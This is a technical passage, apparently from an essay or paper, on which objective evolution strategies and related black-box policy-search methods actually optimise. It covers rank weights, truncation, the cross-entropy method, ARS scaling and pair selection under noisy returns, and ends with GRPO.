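With a finite population, the probability that a step improves the quantile approaches 1 as the population grows, unless the search has already reached a resting point. The population size needed depends on the return function and on $\theta$. Akimoto and Ollivier note that in small populations, truncation acts on average like a different selection function. In the extreme case, where only the better of two policies is kept, a policy with quantile $q$ is kept with probability $1-q$. The average update then points in the same direction as with linear ranks, and the guarantee about the median no longer applies.

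For large populations, we can go a step further and identify the objective. Let $Q(\theta)$ be the cutoff return for a population centred on $\theta$. By definition, the chance of exceeding $Q(\theta)$ from $\theta$ is always $q_0$. Differentiating this identity with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta'\mid\theta)\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}=\frac{p_\theta(Q(\theta))}{q_0}\,\nabla Q(\theta),$$

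where $p_\theta$ is the probability density of returns in the population. The factor in front is a positive number if returns vary continuously around the cutoff. The average update therefore points exactly up the gradient of $Q$, and only its length differs. Truncation does climb a fixed objective, although the objective isn't the average return.

The average return and the cutoff for the best-performing copies can rank policies differently. Suppose 20% of a walking policy's perturbed copies finish the episode with a return of 6,000 and the rest fall with 1,800, while all copies of a standing policy return 5,000. Standing has the higher average, 5,000 to 2,640, and the higher median, 5,000 to 1,800. Walking has the higher cutoff for the best 10%, 6,000 to 5,000. The median is the cutoff for the best half, so a practitioner chooses between these objectives by choosing what fraction of policies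 to keep. Ollivier and colleagues treat the fraction mainly as a matter of efficiency and say that keeping the better half is often not selective enough.

Steady improvement doesn't guarantee a good policy. Akimoto and Ollivier stress that a search can shrink its distribution too early and stall, even though the quantile improves at every step. *Beyond IGO-Flow* (2026) works toward a convergence analysis for continuous parameters, again with truncation weights.

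### Linear ranks and the win probability

Linear centred ranks need a separate treatment. In a population of $n$ independent draws, a policy's rank divided by $n-1$ is the share of the other policies that it beats. On average this share equals its win probability against a random member of the population. Let $D(\theta',\theta)$ be the chance that a policy drawn around $\theta'$ beats one drawn around $\theta$, minus one half, with a tie counting as half a win. By the same device that gave the gradient of the smoothed objective, ES with these ranks moves on average by

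$$\alpha\,G(\theta),\qquad G(\theta)=\nabla_{\theta'}D(\theta',\theta)\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}.$$

This holds for any population size. Antithetic pairs add a small correction, because one of the $n-1$ policies that each policy is ranked against has the opposite perturbation.

The update thus increases the chance that a new perturbed policy beats the current population. We can test whether $G$ is the gradient of a fixed function by checking whether its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. If $G=\nabla V$, then $\partial G_i/\partial\theta_j$ and $\partial G_j/\partial\theta_i$ are the same second derivative of $V$.

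No published proof of the result for rank-based ES seems to exist, so here are the steps. Moving $\theta$ changes $G$ in two ways, because $\theta$ is the centre of both the new policies and their opponents:

$$\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac{\partial^2D}{\partial\theta'_i\,\partial\theta'_j}+\frac{\partial^2D}{\partial\theta'_i\,\partial\theta_j},\qquad\text{evaluated at }\theta'=\theta .$$

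The term with two derivatives in $\theta'$ is symmetric in $i$ and $j$. The mixed term is not. When the two sides swap places, wins become losses, so $D(\theta',\theta)=-D(\theta,\theta')$. Differentiating both sides and setting $\theta'=\theta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2D}{\partial\theta'_i\,\partial\theta_j}=-\frac{\partial^2D}{\partial\theta'_j\,\partial\theta_i}.$$

The mixed term is antisymmetric, so exchanging $i$ and $j$ flips its sign. If it is nonzero anywhere, the matrix of derivatives of $G$ is not symmetric, so $G$ is not the gradient of any function. The term is always zero when there is a single parameter, because the only entry must equal its own negative, but it can be nonzero when there are two or more.

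The mixed term is also zero if returns take only two values, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success. If $P(\theta)$ is the success rate of the population, then $D(\theta',\theta)=\tfrac12\big(P(\theta')-P(\theta)\big)$, which has no mixed derivatives. An update based on linear ranks then follows the gradient of the success rate, as an update based on raw returns does, provided that tied policies each receive the average of their ranks.

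### A robot with three possible returns

Three possible returns are enough to lose the fixed objective. Suppose a robot has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and $\sigma=1$. It falls and earns 0 if $x$ is negative. If $x$ is positive, it stands and earns 1, or walks and earns 2 if $y$ is positive too. Write $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard normal number lies below a given value and $\varphi$ for its density. A perturbed policy stays up with probability $\Phi(x)$ and walks with probability $\Phi(x)\Phi(y)$. Working out the win probability and differentiating gives

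$$G(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(\varphi(x),\ \Phi(x)^2\varphi(y)\big).$$

The square appears because being able to walk changes the result of a comparison only when both the policy and its opponent stay up. Any policy that stays up beats one that falls, even if it cannot walk. The component for $x$ does not depend on $y$, but the component for $y$ depends on $x$, so the test fails at every point.

For a gradient, the total climb between two points is the same along every route. We can check this by adding up the update's component along two routes from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$:

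| Route | Climb with linear ranks | Climb with raw returns |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $x$, then $y$ | 0.341 + 0.242 = 0.583 | 0.791 + 0.574 = 1.365 |
| Raise $y$, then $x$ | 0.009 + 0.341 = 0.350 | 0.108 + 1.257 = 1.365 |

With raw returns, both routes give the same total, the difference in average return between the two populations. With ranks, one route gives an increase of 0.583 and the other 0.350, so no fixed objective can match both. The totals differ because raising $y$ adds almost nothing while most policies fall, and much more once most of them stand.

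One escape remains. Truncation's update was not exactly the gradient of a quantile either, but it pointed the same way, which is enough for it to climb the quantile. In the robot's case there is a similar function:

$$G(x,y)=\tfrac12\Phi(x)^2\,\nabla\Big(\Phi(y)-\frac1{\Phi(x)}\Big).$$

The update climbs $\Phi(y)-1/\Phi(x)$, at a speed that depends on $x$. In two dimensions, such a function always exists near any point where the update isn't zero.

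In three dimensions it generally doesn't. Add a third parameter $z$, and let a walking robot run and earn 3 if $z$ is positive. The update becomes

$$G(x,y,z)=\tfrac12\big(\varphi(x),\ \Phi(x)^2\varphi(y),\ \Phi(x)^2\Phi(y)^2\varphi(z)\big).$$

A field in three dimensions can be parallel to a gradient only if its dot product with its own curl is zero everywhere. For this field the product is $\tfrac12\Phi(x)^2\Phi(y)\varphi(x)\varphi(y)\varphi(z)$, which is positive everywhere, so no fixed function has a gradient that points along the update throughout the parameter space.

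The robot still improves. All three components of the update and of the gradient of the average return are positive, so a small average step always raises the average return. A search can therefore make steady progress on a measure without following its gradient. But progress in average return isn't guaranteed in general. In the earlier population of twenty policies, ranks and raw returns moved a parameter in opposite directions.

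### Where linear ranks and average return part ways

A comparison with truncation explains the difference. Linear ranks are an even mixture of truncation rules, one for every possible cutoff. If $Q_s(\theta)$ is the return below which a share $s$ of the population falls, and returns vary continuously, then

$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\int_0^1\nabla Q_s(\theta)\,ds,\qquad G(\theta)=\int_0^1 p_\theta(Q_s(\theta))\,\nabla Q_s(\theta)\,ds .$$

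The raw-return and linear-rank updates both combine the gradients of all the quantiles. Raw returns weight them equally, while linear ranks weight each one by the density of returns around it. A quantile where returns are crowded gets a large weight, because a small gain there moves a sample past many others, and a quantile among a few widely spaced high scores gets a small one. These weights change with the density as $\theta$ moves, so the rank-based mixture has no fixed objective, even though each quantile is a fixed objective on its own.

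If a parameter change raises all quantiles by the same amount, the two updates point in the same direction. They diverge when a change helps some of the perturbed policies and hurts others, for example by making the walkers faster but more likely to fall.

A fixed weighting would not cause this problem. Ackermann and Peluchetti describe a method that weights each perturbed policy by an exponential function of its score and divides by the sum of the weights. A policy's share also depends on the rest of the population here, but the method follows the gradient of a fixed function, the logarithm of the average exponential score, as long as the constant in the exponent stays the same. Dividing by the sum is consistent with a fixed objective because the division comes from differentiating the logarithm.

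The closest published result concerns the shape of the perturbations. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) study EGGROLL, an ES for language models that saves memory by perturbing each weight matrix with products of random columns and rows. They prove that, with raw returns, the average update is a gradient for every return function only if the perturbations are spherically symmetric, meaning all directions are equally likely at every length. Gaussian perturbations meet this condition, but EGGROLL's don't. Linear ranks can stop the average update from being a gradient even with Gaussian perturbations, so ranking is a separate cause.

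Kaya and Hashemi also show that the loss can matter. They construct a function with a strict local maximum that remains a maximum after smoothing. When each perturbation is a single column times a single row, the average update pushes the search away from this maximum along one direction. When each perturbation is a sum of two such products, the update pulls the search back.

The antisymmetric term in linear ranks can't do this on its own. Suppose $\theta^*$ is a strict maximum of the win probability against its own population, with negative curvature in every direction. Near $\theta^*$, the antisymmetric term moves the search at right angles to its displacement from $\theta^*$, which turns the path without lengthening the displacement. Small average steps therefore lead back to $\theta^*$, perhaps along a spiral. But a point can meet this condition without being a maximum of the average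 return.

### When the perturbations are small

The disagreement between ranks and raw returns disappears as $\sigma$ shrinks, if the return is smooth and deterministic and its gradient $g$ is not zero. Over a short distance the return is nearly linear, $R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\approx R(\theta)+\sigma\,g\cdot\epsilon$, so the order of the population depends only on how far each perturbation goes in the direction of $g$. All other directions average out. For linear centred ranks,

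$$\mathbb E[u\,\epsilon]\ \to\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\approx0.28\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

In the limit of small $\sigma$, the update points along the true gradient, but its length doesn't depend on how steep the return is. The choice of rank rule changes this length but not the direction, so every rank-based ES climbs the return itself. The rule also determines how fast the error in direction shrinks with $\sigma$. With linear centred ranks, the error falls with the square of $\sigma$, because the weights above and below the median mirror each other and the terms proportional to $\sigma$ cancel. With truncation, it generally falls only in proportion to $\sigma$. For example, the return that cuts off the best 10% is about $R(\theta)+1.28\,\sigma\lVert g\rVert$, so its gradient also has a component toward places where the return is steeper.

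How small $\sigma$ has to be depends on the curvature. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, study how well one can recover the gradient's direction from a ranking of points at a distance $a$ from the centre, in opposite pairs. For a quadratic function, the quantity that matters is

$$\tau_a=\frac{a\,(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})}{2\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures. It compares how much the curved part of the function varies around the sphere with the size of the slope. Curvature that is the same in all directions has no effect, however strong it is, because it shifts all the points by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

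Pan and colleagues guarantee an angular error of at most $\delta$ if $\tau_a$ is below a constant times $\delta/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. A Gaussian perturbation is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ long, so ES would have to shrink $\sigma$ roughly in proportion to $1/d$ to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Their method also searches for directions consistent with the ranking, whereas ES takes a weighted average of the perturbations, so the formula is only a rough guide for ES.

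When the condition holds, full rankings need far fewer evaluations than the signs of the differences within pairs. For 10,000 parameters and an error of 0.0001 radians, Pan and colleagues put the leading terms at 20,000 for full rankings and 100 million for signs, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the curvature can be arbitrarily large compared with the slope, this advantage disappears in the worst case. Signs have their own advantage on quadratic functions, where curvature cancels exactly within an antithetic pair, so an ES that ranks only within pairs follows the true gradient on average at any $\sigma$.

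The linear approximation fails at a jump in the return, such as the point where a robot starts to fall. At a fixed $\sigma$ it also fails near a peak, where the slope is small compared with the curvature. For smooth functions, *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms on Smooth Functions* (2025) claims the first explicit convergence rates for a rank-based method of this kind.

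Ranking also leaves the best single policy unchanged at any $\sigma$. If returns are deterministic, the policy with the highest return ranks first, or ties for first, in every population that contains it. Some algorithms, such as the search in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, compare one perturbed copy at a time with the current policy and keep the better one. They therefore never lower the return, even though they use only comparisons. ES can lower it, because it moves the centre of a population, and the new centre may be a policy it has not evaluated.

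## What do ranks reward when the same policy can score differently each time?

The policy with the highest average return always ranks first in a population if returns are deterministic, but it may usually rank last if they vary between episodes. Suppose policy A returns 100 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, while policy B always returns 5. A averages 10, twice as much as B, but B scores higher nine times in ten when each runs for a single episode. The ranks don't reflect that A wins by 95 points and loses by only 5.

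Running more episodes helps only if the program averages the returns before ranking them. If it ranks each episode separately and then averages the ranks, more episodes only make B's lead more certain.

| Episodes averaged before ranking | Chance that A ranks above B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 19 | 86% |
| 21 | 64% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 100 | 94% |

The chance drops after 19 episodes because one return of 100 no longer lifts A's average above 5, and A needs two.

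*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) calls an iteration misranked if the noisy order of the population differs from its true order. Misranking may do little harm if errors in both directions are equally likely, because they cancel over many iterations. Here nine in ten comparisons are wrong and every error favours B, so the errors add up.

The problem doesn't arise when scores record only success or failure, because ranks and average return then both follow the success rate.

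### Why smaller perturbations don't help

When returns are smooth and deterministic, ranks and raw returns give the same update direction once $\sigma$ is small. This no longer holds when returns are noisy. Shrinking $\sigma$ makes the policies in a population more alike without reducing the randomness in each episode, so that randomness determines more of the comparisons between them.

To see the effect on an update, let a parameter $x$ between 0 and 1 be the probability that the agent gambles as A does. Otherwise it plays safe and earns 5. Its average return is $5+5x$, so raw returns favour raising $x$. A gamble beats a safe episode with probability 0.1 and loses to it with probability 0.9. Whatever the opponent does, switching from safe play to gambling therefore lowers the chance of winning minus the chance of losing by 0.8. With ties counted as half a win, the advantage of a policy at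 $x'$ over one at $x$ is

$$D(x',x)=-0.4\,(x'-x).$$

The average return has a slope of +5 and the win probability has a slope of −0.4, at every $x$ and for any size of perturbation. So as long as the perturbed values stay between 0 and 1, ES with raw returns raises $x$ on average and ES with linear ranks lowers it.

If each policy's returns scatter symmetrically around their average, two policies with the same average beat each other equally often, even if one's returns vary far more. For small $\sigma$, linear ranks then still follow the gradient of the average return. A's returns, however, are lopsided, with many small losses and a rare large gain.

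A larger population doesn't remove the bias either. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) argues that noise affects CMA-ES only marginally, noting that it evaluates many similar policies and averages over them. This averaging steadies the update, but a rank-based search averages ranks rather than scores, so in the gambling example a larger population only makes $x$ fall more reliably.

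### The cross-entropy method climbs a quantile

Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat (2003), in *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search*, describe the cross-entropy method as a loop:

1. Draw $N$ samples from a probability distribution and score each one.
2. Find the score that separates the best fraction $\rho$ from the rest.
3. Refit the distribution to that fraction by maximum likelihood. For a Gaussian, this means taking the mean and variance of the samples kept.
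4. Mix the refitted distribution with the old one, so that the search doesn't rule out an option too early.

Mannor and colleagues kept the best 1–3% of samples, usually a few tens. Their method always found the optimal policy on several mazes in which moves sometimes failed at random, so it can work despite noise.

Without noise, the cross-entropy method improves a quantile of the population's returns by keeping the best-scoring fraction of policies. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that under noise the method also optimises a quantile instead of the average return. This quantile includes the luck in each episode, so the method can favour a policy with a lower average return, even after the search has narrowed to a single policy.

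Suppose a population mixes two policies, A and B. For each policy, take the return that it reaches in a fraction $\rho$ of its episodes, and let A be the policy for which this return is higher. The cutoff lies between the two returns, so A reaches it at least a fraction $\rho$ of the time and B at most that often. With each refit, A's share of the population therefore grows or stays the same, regardless of the two policies' average returns.

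With A and B in equal shares, 5% of all samples return 100. If the method keeps the best 5%, it keeps only samples from A. If it keeps the best 20%, three quarters of those samples come from B, and A's share falls from 50% to 25% after one round of selection and 12.5% after two. Keeping 5% finds the policy with the better average, but it would make the same choice if A's rare success returned 6 instead of 100, even though A's average would then be only 0.6.

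*Cross-Entropy method: convergence issues for extended implementation* gives an example in which the method converges on the worse of two options. The first option scores 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0, and the second always scores 1. When the method keeps the best 10% of samples, it selects only those in which the first option scored 2.

Goschin and colleagues propose Proportional CE, a variant that optimises the expected value. They tested it on modified versions of established noisy environments and report that it can replace the standard method and find better solutions.

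Weighting each sample in proportion to its return, as the variant's name suggests, would explain why this works. Luck then averages out, because a policy with average return $F$ receives, on average, a weight proportional to $F$. If the search chooses among a fixed list of policies with positive average returns, one refit in a large population changes the population's average from $\mathbb E[F]$ to

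$$\frac{\mathbb E[F^2]}{\mathbb E[F]}\ \ge\ \mathbb E[F].$$

If the shares start equal, A's share grows to 67%, 80% and 89% after one, two and three rounds. Akimoto and Ollivier also prove that selection in proportion to score improves the expected score.

Proportional weights lack two advantages of ranks. A single huge return can dominate the update, and adding a constant to every return changes the speed of the search. If 1,000 were added to every return, A's share would grow from 50% to only 50.1% in one round. The weights also can't be negative, so a task with negative returns needs an offset or some other rescaling.

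### When ranks favour caution and when they favour risk

Suppose one policy has normally distributed returns with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A more erratic policy averages 900 with a standard deviation of 300. The fraction that the search keeps determines which one it prefers:

| Fraction kept | Cutoff for the steady policy | Cutoff for the erratic policy | Preferred policy |
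|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,128 | 1,284 | erratic |
| 31% | 1,050 | 1,050 | neither |
| 50% | 1,000 | 900 | steady |
| 90% | 872 | 516 | steady |

When returns are normally distributed, keeping the top half of candidates is neutral towards risk, because the median equals the average. Keeping a smaller fraction rewards variability, and keeping a larger one penalises it. At 10%, each extra point of standard deviation is worth 1.28 points of average return. The cross-entropy method normally keeps a small fraction, so it tends to favour risk.

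At the extremes, the search would score a policy by its best possible return (maxmax) or its worst (maxmin). *Quantile Maximization* discusses both rules as ways for people to make decisions. A common criticism is that they base a choice on outcomes that may be very unlikely. For example, a person who followed maxmin would never drive, because a crash is possible.

When returns are lopsided, even linear ranks are no longer neutral towards risk. They favour B, the cautious choice, because A's advantage comes from a rare large gain, but they favour the riskier choice when the rare event is a large loss. Suppose a fast gait returns 6,000 in nine episodes out of ten but falls immediately in the tenth and returns 0, averaging 5,400. A careful gait always returns 5,700. The fast gait wins 90% of comparisons, so linear ranks favour it, and so does any rule that keeps less than the best 90%. In both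 examples, linear ranks favour the policy that usually scores higher, however large the rare gain or loss is.

The size of a bad return matters most when failures during training are expensive, as on a real robot. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (*Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, 2022) point out that ranking-based methods can easily keep sampling regions with poor returns, even when the centre of the search distribution is a good solution.

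### Averaging before ranking

Averaging several episodes per policy weakens the effect of noise on ranks, because averaging over $m$ episodes divides the standard deviation of the score by $\sqrt m$. In the earlier example, selection favors the erratic policy over the steady one when the search keeps less than 31% of candidates after one episode each, less than 16% after averaging four, and less than 2.3% after averaging sixteen. Averaging also makes lopsided returns more symmetric, though this takes many episodes when a rare event causes the lopsidedness.

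If a search runs sixteen episodes per policy instead of one, a fixed episode budget forces it to test fewer policies or run fewer iterations. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, found that CMA-ES did best with many episodes per policy, but that too many made it worse. On the mountain car task with random starts, the best setting was 20 episodes per policy. When they added noise to the agent's observations, the best setting was 10, although they tried fewer settings there.

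Dinu and Bonet-Monroig (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, calculate how many times to repeat an evaluation. They derive a lower bound on the expected improvement from one iteration of CMA-ES, given the noise level and how fast the function's gradient can change, and choose the number of repetitions that maximises this bound. They assume additive Gaussian noise, which causes relatively little trouble for linear ranks because it is symmetric. Their formula doesn't cover cases such as a robot that falls in one episode out of ten.

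Which method works can also depend on how the noise varies between policies. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) compares several versions of CMA-ES. One version that ranks the noisy evaluations did particularly well when the noise was equally strong everywhere. At the same noise level, it did poorly against a competitor when the noise was what the paper calls sinusoidal proportional.

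### Shared random seeds

Another remedy, which needs no extra episodes, is to give all policies in an iteration the same random seed. They then face the same starting position and disturbances, so an easy start no longer lifts one policy above another. With raw returns this is safe, because it leaves the average difference between two policies unchanged and usually makes the measured difference less noisy.

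With ranks, shared seeds can introduce their own bias. Suppose policy C scores 1 through 10, in order, on ten possible starts, while policy D scores 2 through 10 on the first nine and 1 on the last. Both earn the same ten scores, so their averages are equal. Neither has an advantage when each gets a separate random start, but D wins nine times out of ten when they share one.

Shared seeds also don't solve the problem of rare large gains. Suppose raising a parameter lowers the return by 1 point on nine starts out of ten and raises it by 100 on the tenth, for an average gain of 9.1 points. But if the whole population shares one start per iteration, and perturbations are small and ranks linear, the update lowers the parameter in nine iterations out of ten and raises it in the tenth, by the same amount each time. Averaging each policy's returns over many shared starts before ranking would fix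 this, but it takes more episodes per policy.

### Racing until the order is clear

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel reduce the number of episodes needed for averaging by rerunning only the policies whose selection is still undecided. Their version of CMA-ES selects the best $\mu$ of $\lambda$ policies in each iteration. After each round of episodes, it calculates for each policy an interval that should contain the policy's true average return. It selects a policy once its interval lies entirely above those of at least $\lambda-\mu$ others, and discards a policy once its interval lies entirely below those of at least $\mu$ others.

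With a probability chosen in advance, every policy selected this way really is among the best $\mu$ by average return. The guarantee requires known lower and upper bounds on the return. If these bounds are $w$ apart, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends

$$w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

on either side of the average of $t$ episodes, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error for that interval. To separate A from B, each side must shrink to 2.5 points. At $\delta=0.05$ that takes about 2,950 episodes for each policy. The empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed spread of the returns, needs about 1,050. Both figures leave out the correction for checking many intervals, which raises them further.

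Heidrich-Meisner and Igel capped the race at 50 episodes per policy. If the race is undecided at that limit, the program ranks the remaining policies by their average scores. This puts A ahead of B about 89% of the time, far more often than ranking by a single episode does, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Racing sped up learning on both versions of mountain car. On the version without observation noise, both kinds of race succeeded in more than 80% of runs at all nine settings tested, while ordinary CMA-ES did so at 18 of 32. This comparison somewhat favors racing, because the settings for ordinary CMA-ES covered a wider range of initial step sizes and included single-episode evaluation. On a simulated swimmer with four segments, racing helped at first but then did poorly, while ordinary CMA-ES succeeded in more than half its runs at 5 of 12 settings. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspect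 that the limit of 50 was too high, so each update took too many episodes. Their later paper, *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, reconsiders the rule of running each undecided policy exactly once between comparisons.

A race makes average return the objective again only if it compares averages. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a race that compares single episodes in pairs to find the Smith set, the smallest group of policies that each win more often than they lose against every policy outside the group. Between A and B, this set contains only B, however many episodes the race runs. The Smith set is a sensible goal when someone can say which of two episodes is better but can't put a number on either.

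### Dropping the ranks

A search can also do without ranks when numerical returns are available. *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Hüttenrauch and Neumann, 2024) improves MORE, an algorithm that fits a quadratic function to the returns by regression. The fit pools noisy episodes from different policies, and because it uses the size of each return, it estimates the average return instead of a typical one. MORE then moves its Gaussian search distribution toward higher predicted returns and limits how far it can change in one step.

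They report results comparable to the leading methods on standard test functions and clearly better than ranking-based methods on episodic reinforcement learning tasks. The algorithms also differ in how they control their steps, so these results don't isolate the effect of ranking. A full quadratic model is also impractical for large policies. It would need about 14 billion coefficients for the humanoid network of about 167,000 weights that Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested.

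## Do dividing by the spread of returns and discarding weak directions also change the objective?

ARS uses the size of each return, so it avoids the problems that come from ranking. But it makes two changes of its own to basic random search. It divides each step by the standard deviation of the returns, and some versions discard part of the antithetic pairs before taking the step. If the search keeps $b$ of its $N$ pairs, the update is

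$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{b\,s}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_{(k)})-R(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_{(k)})\big]\,\epsilon_{(k)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and the pairs stand in order of their better return. Mania and colleagues, who complained that ranks and Adam obscure the objective of ES, derived no objective for either change. Dividing by the spread turns out to be nearly harmless on a single task with a large population. Discarding pairs is not.

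### Dividing by the spread

In any one iteration, ARS divides every pair's contribution by the same number, so the step keeps its direction. (The paper is inconsistent about which returns enter $s$. The text uses all $2N$ and the algorithm only the $2b$ it keeps, but this affects only the length of the step.)

With a large population, $s$ is close to the true spread of returns around $\theta$, written $s(\theta)$. The average step is then proportional to $\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)/s(\theta)$. This step has the same direction as the gradient of the smoothed objective $F_\sigma$ and is zero at the same points, so the search still climbs $F_\sigma$, but at a different speed. Mania and colleagues remark that a tuned schedule of step sizes could probably have had the same effect.

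Dividing by the spread does change how much each iteration counts. On a smooth slope with gradient $g$ and no randomness in the returns, the spread is about $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$, so the steps have about the same length however steep the slope is. *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship in an ES for language models, dividing by the spread of rewards instead of the gradient's length. If the returns also vary by chance, the spread is larger and the steps are shorter.

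This reweighting is harmless if every iteration tests policies under the same mix of conditions, as in ARS, where each episode draws its own random start. Suppose instead that a robot trains on flat ground in half the iterations and on rough ground in the other half. Raising one parameter increases the return by 10 points on flat ground, where returns have a spread of 50, and reduces it by 40 points on rough ground, where the spread is 1,000. After the division, the gain counts as 0.2 and the loss as 0.04, so the search raises the parameter even though this lowers the average return by 15 points.

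### Small populations

A small population causes a different problem, because ARS computes $s$ from the same returns that it divides by $s$. A rare high return increases both the differences and $s$, so the division shrinks the steps that contain the large gain.

In the extreme case of a single pair, the standard deviation of the two returns is half the distance between them, so dividing their difference by it always gives +2 or −2. The result depends only on which return is higher, as with ranks.

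The earlier gambling example shows how quickly this wears off. Policy A returns 100 in one episode out of ten and 0 otherwise, while policy B always returns 5. Suppose that every pair compares A with B. On average A is ahead by 5 points, so the raw update moves toward A. Dividing by the spread gives these averages:

| Pairs per iteration | Average push toward A after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|
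| 1 | −1.60 |
| 10 | −0.45 |
| 20 | −0.03 |
| 30 | +0.12 |
| Very many | +0.23 |

With 20 pairs or fewer, the search moves toward B, the policy with the lower average. In an iteration where A never scores 100, the spread is only 2.5, so dividing by it turns A's small loss of 5 points into a large step toward B. This bias disappears as the population grows, unlike the bias from ranks. ARS therefore shares the fault that Mania and colleagues found in ES only when populations are small and returns are skewed.

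### Keeping the pairs with the best single return

Mania and colleagues give two reasons for discarding pairs. Returns are noisy, so a pair can favor the wrong direction. And if both policies in a pair score badly compared with the rest, moving in either direction may make the policy worse. They therefore sort the pairs by the higher of the two returns and keep the top $b$.

Suppose the two policies that change a first parameter return 1,000 and 900, and the two that change a second parameter return 600 and 100. An update that uses both pairs is proportional to (100, 500), so it mostly changes the second parameter. If the search keeps only the pair with the higher best return, the update is proportional to (100, 0) and changes only the first parameter, even though the second pair has the larger difference in returns.

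A pair in which both copies do badly still matters to the smoothed objective, which averages over all perturbed copies. Moving from copies that score 100 toward copies that score 600 raises this average. Discarding these pairs therefore weakens the pressure toward policies that tolerate perturbation. Some pressure remains, because a pair with one good and one bad copy stays in the update with its full difference.

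Discarding weak directions is harmless on a smooth slope without noise. The better return in each pair exceeds the return at the centre by half the difference between the pair's two returns, so the pairs with the best returns also have the largest differences. The average step is longer, but by symmetry it still points along the gradient.

Noise breaks this equivalence, because the best return in a pair may be lucky. Suppose A returns 100 in one episode out of 30, for an average of 3.3, and B still returns 5. In a typical iteration with 300 pairs, A scores 100 in ten of them. The differences add up to $10\times95-290\times5=-500$, so the full update moves toward B. If the search keeps only the best 30 pairs, those include all ten of A's successes but only 20 of its 290 failures. The sum becomes $10\times95-20\times5=+850$, and the update moves toward A. More pairs don't help, since the proportions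 stay the same. This selection favours risk, as the cross-entropy method does when it keeps a small fraction of its samples.

As with ranks, the usual derivation of a fixed objective fails when weak directions are discarded, because a return counts only if it or the return from the opposite perturbation is above a cutoff that changes with the population. Mania and colleagues say they cannot be certain of the effect without theoretical work.

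Their case for the rule is empirical. With normalized observations, ARS needed these numbers of episodes to reach each task's threshold:

| Task | All pairs | Best pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 427 | 427 |
| Hopper | 3,013 | 1,973 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,720 | 1,707 |
| Walker2d | 89,600 | 24,000 |
| Ant | 60,533 | 20,800 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | 142,600 |

The gains on Walker2d and Ant are large, and selection also roughly halved the number of episodes on these tasks when the observations were not normalized. But the version with selection could hardly have done worse, because keeping all the pairs was one of its permitted settings, and Mania and colleagues chose the best setting for each task on the same three seeds that they report. The figures for Swimmer and Humanoid are identical because tuning found nothing better than keeping every pair. The table also counts episodes until a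 return threshold, so it measures how useful the selection rule is, not which function the search climbs.

### Adam, weight decay and episode caps

Adam scales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so it can greatly change the direction of a step when the gradients are exact. For example, a constant gradient of (10, 0.1) produces a step with two equal components, although neither changes sign.

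In ES, Adam usually changes the direction of the update much less. Each coordinate of the gradient estimate is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. In a policy with many parameters, this sum is mostly noise, and the noise is about equally strong in every coordinate. Adam therefore divides all coordinates by nearly the same number, much like the division by the spread in ARS. Only parameters whose effect stands out from the noise get a different divisor.

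Weight decay is a more serious matter in combination with scaling. A search that divides its gradient by the spread and also shrinks the parameters at a rate $\lambda$ comes to rest where

$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\lambda\,s(\theta)\,\theta .$$

The division introduces $s(\theta)$, which makes the penalty on large parameters grow with the spread of returns instead of staying fixed. If the spread rises a thousandfold during training, the penalty on the same parameters, measured in points of return, also rises a thousandfold. Ranks have a similar effect because they also fix the scale of the weights. ARS avoids this problem because it has no weight decay.

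An episode cap that adapts to the population changes the return, and therefore the objective, as long as the cap cuts episodes short. Suppose that early in training the average Humanoid episode lasts 110 steps and the cap is twice that, 220 steps. With a survival bonus of 5, standing still now returns 1,100 instead of 5,000. The policy that moves forward and falls at step 200 still returns 1,200, so it beats standing. As policies stay up longer, the cap rises and standing regains its advantage, but by then the search may have found a policy that walks. This might have helped ES on Humanoid, but this is only a guess.

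### A separate scale for each question

The robot on flat and rough ground went wrong because each terrain had its own divisor. A popular method for training language models also uses a separate divisor for each question, by design.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is the same scaling step as in ES. Unlike a zeroth-order method, it then uses derivatives to make answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

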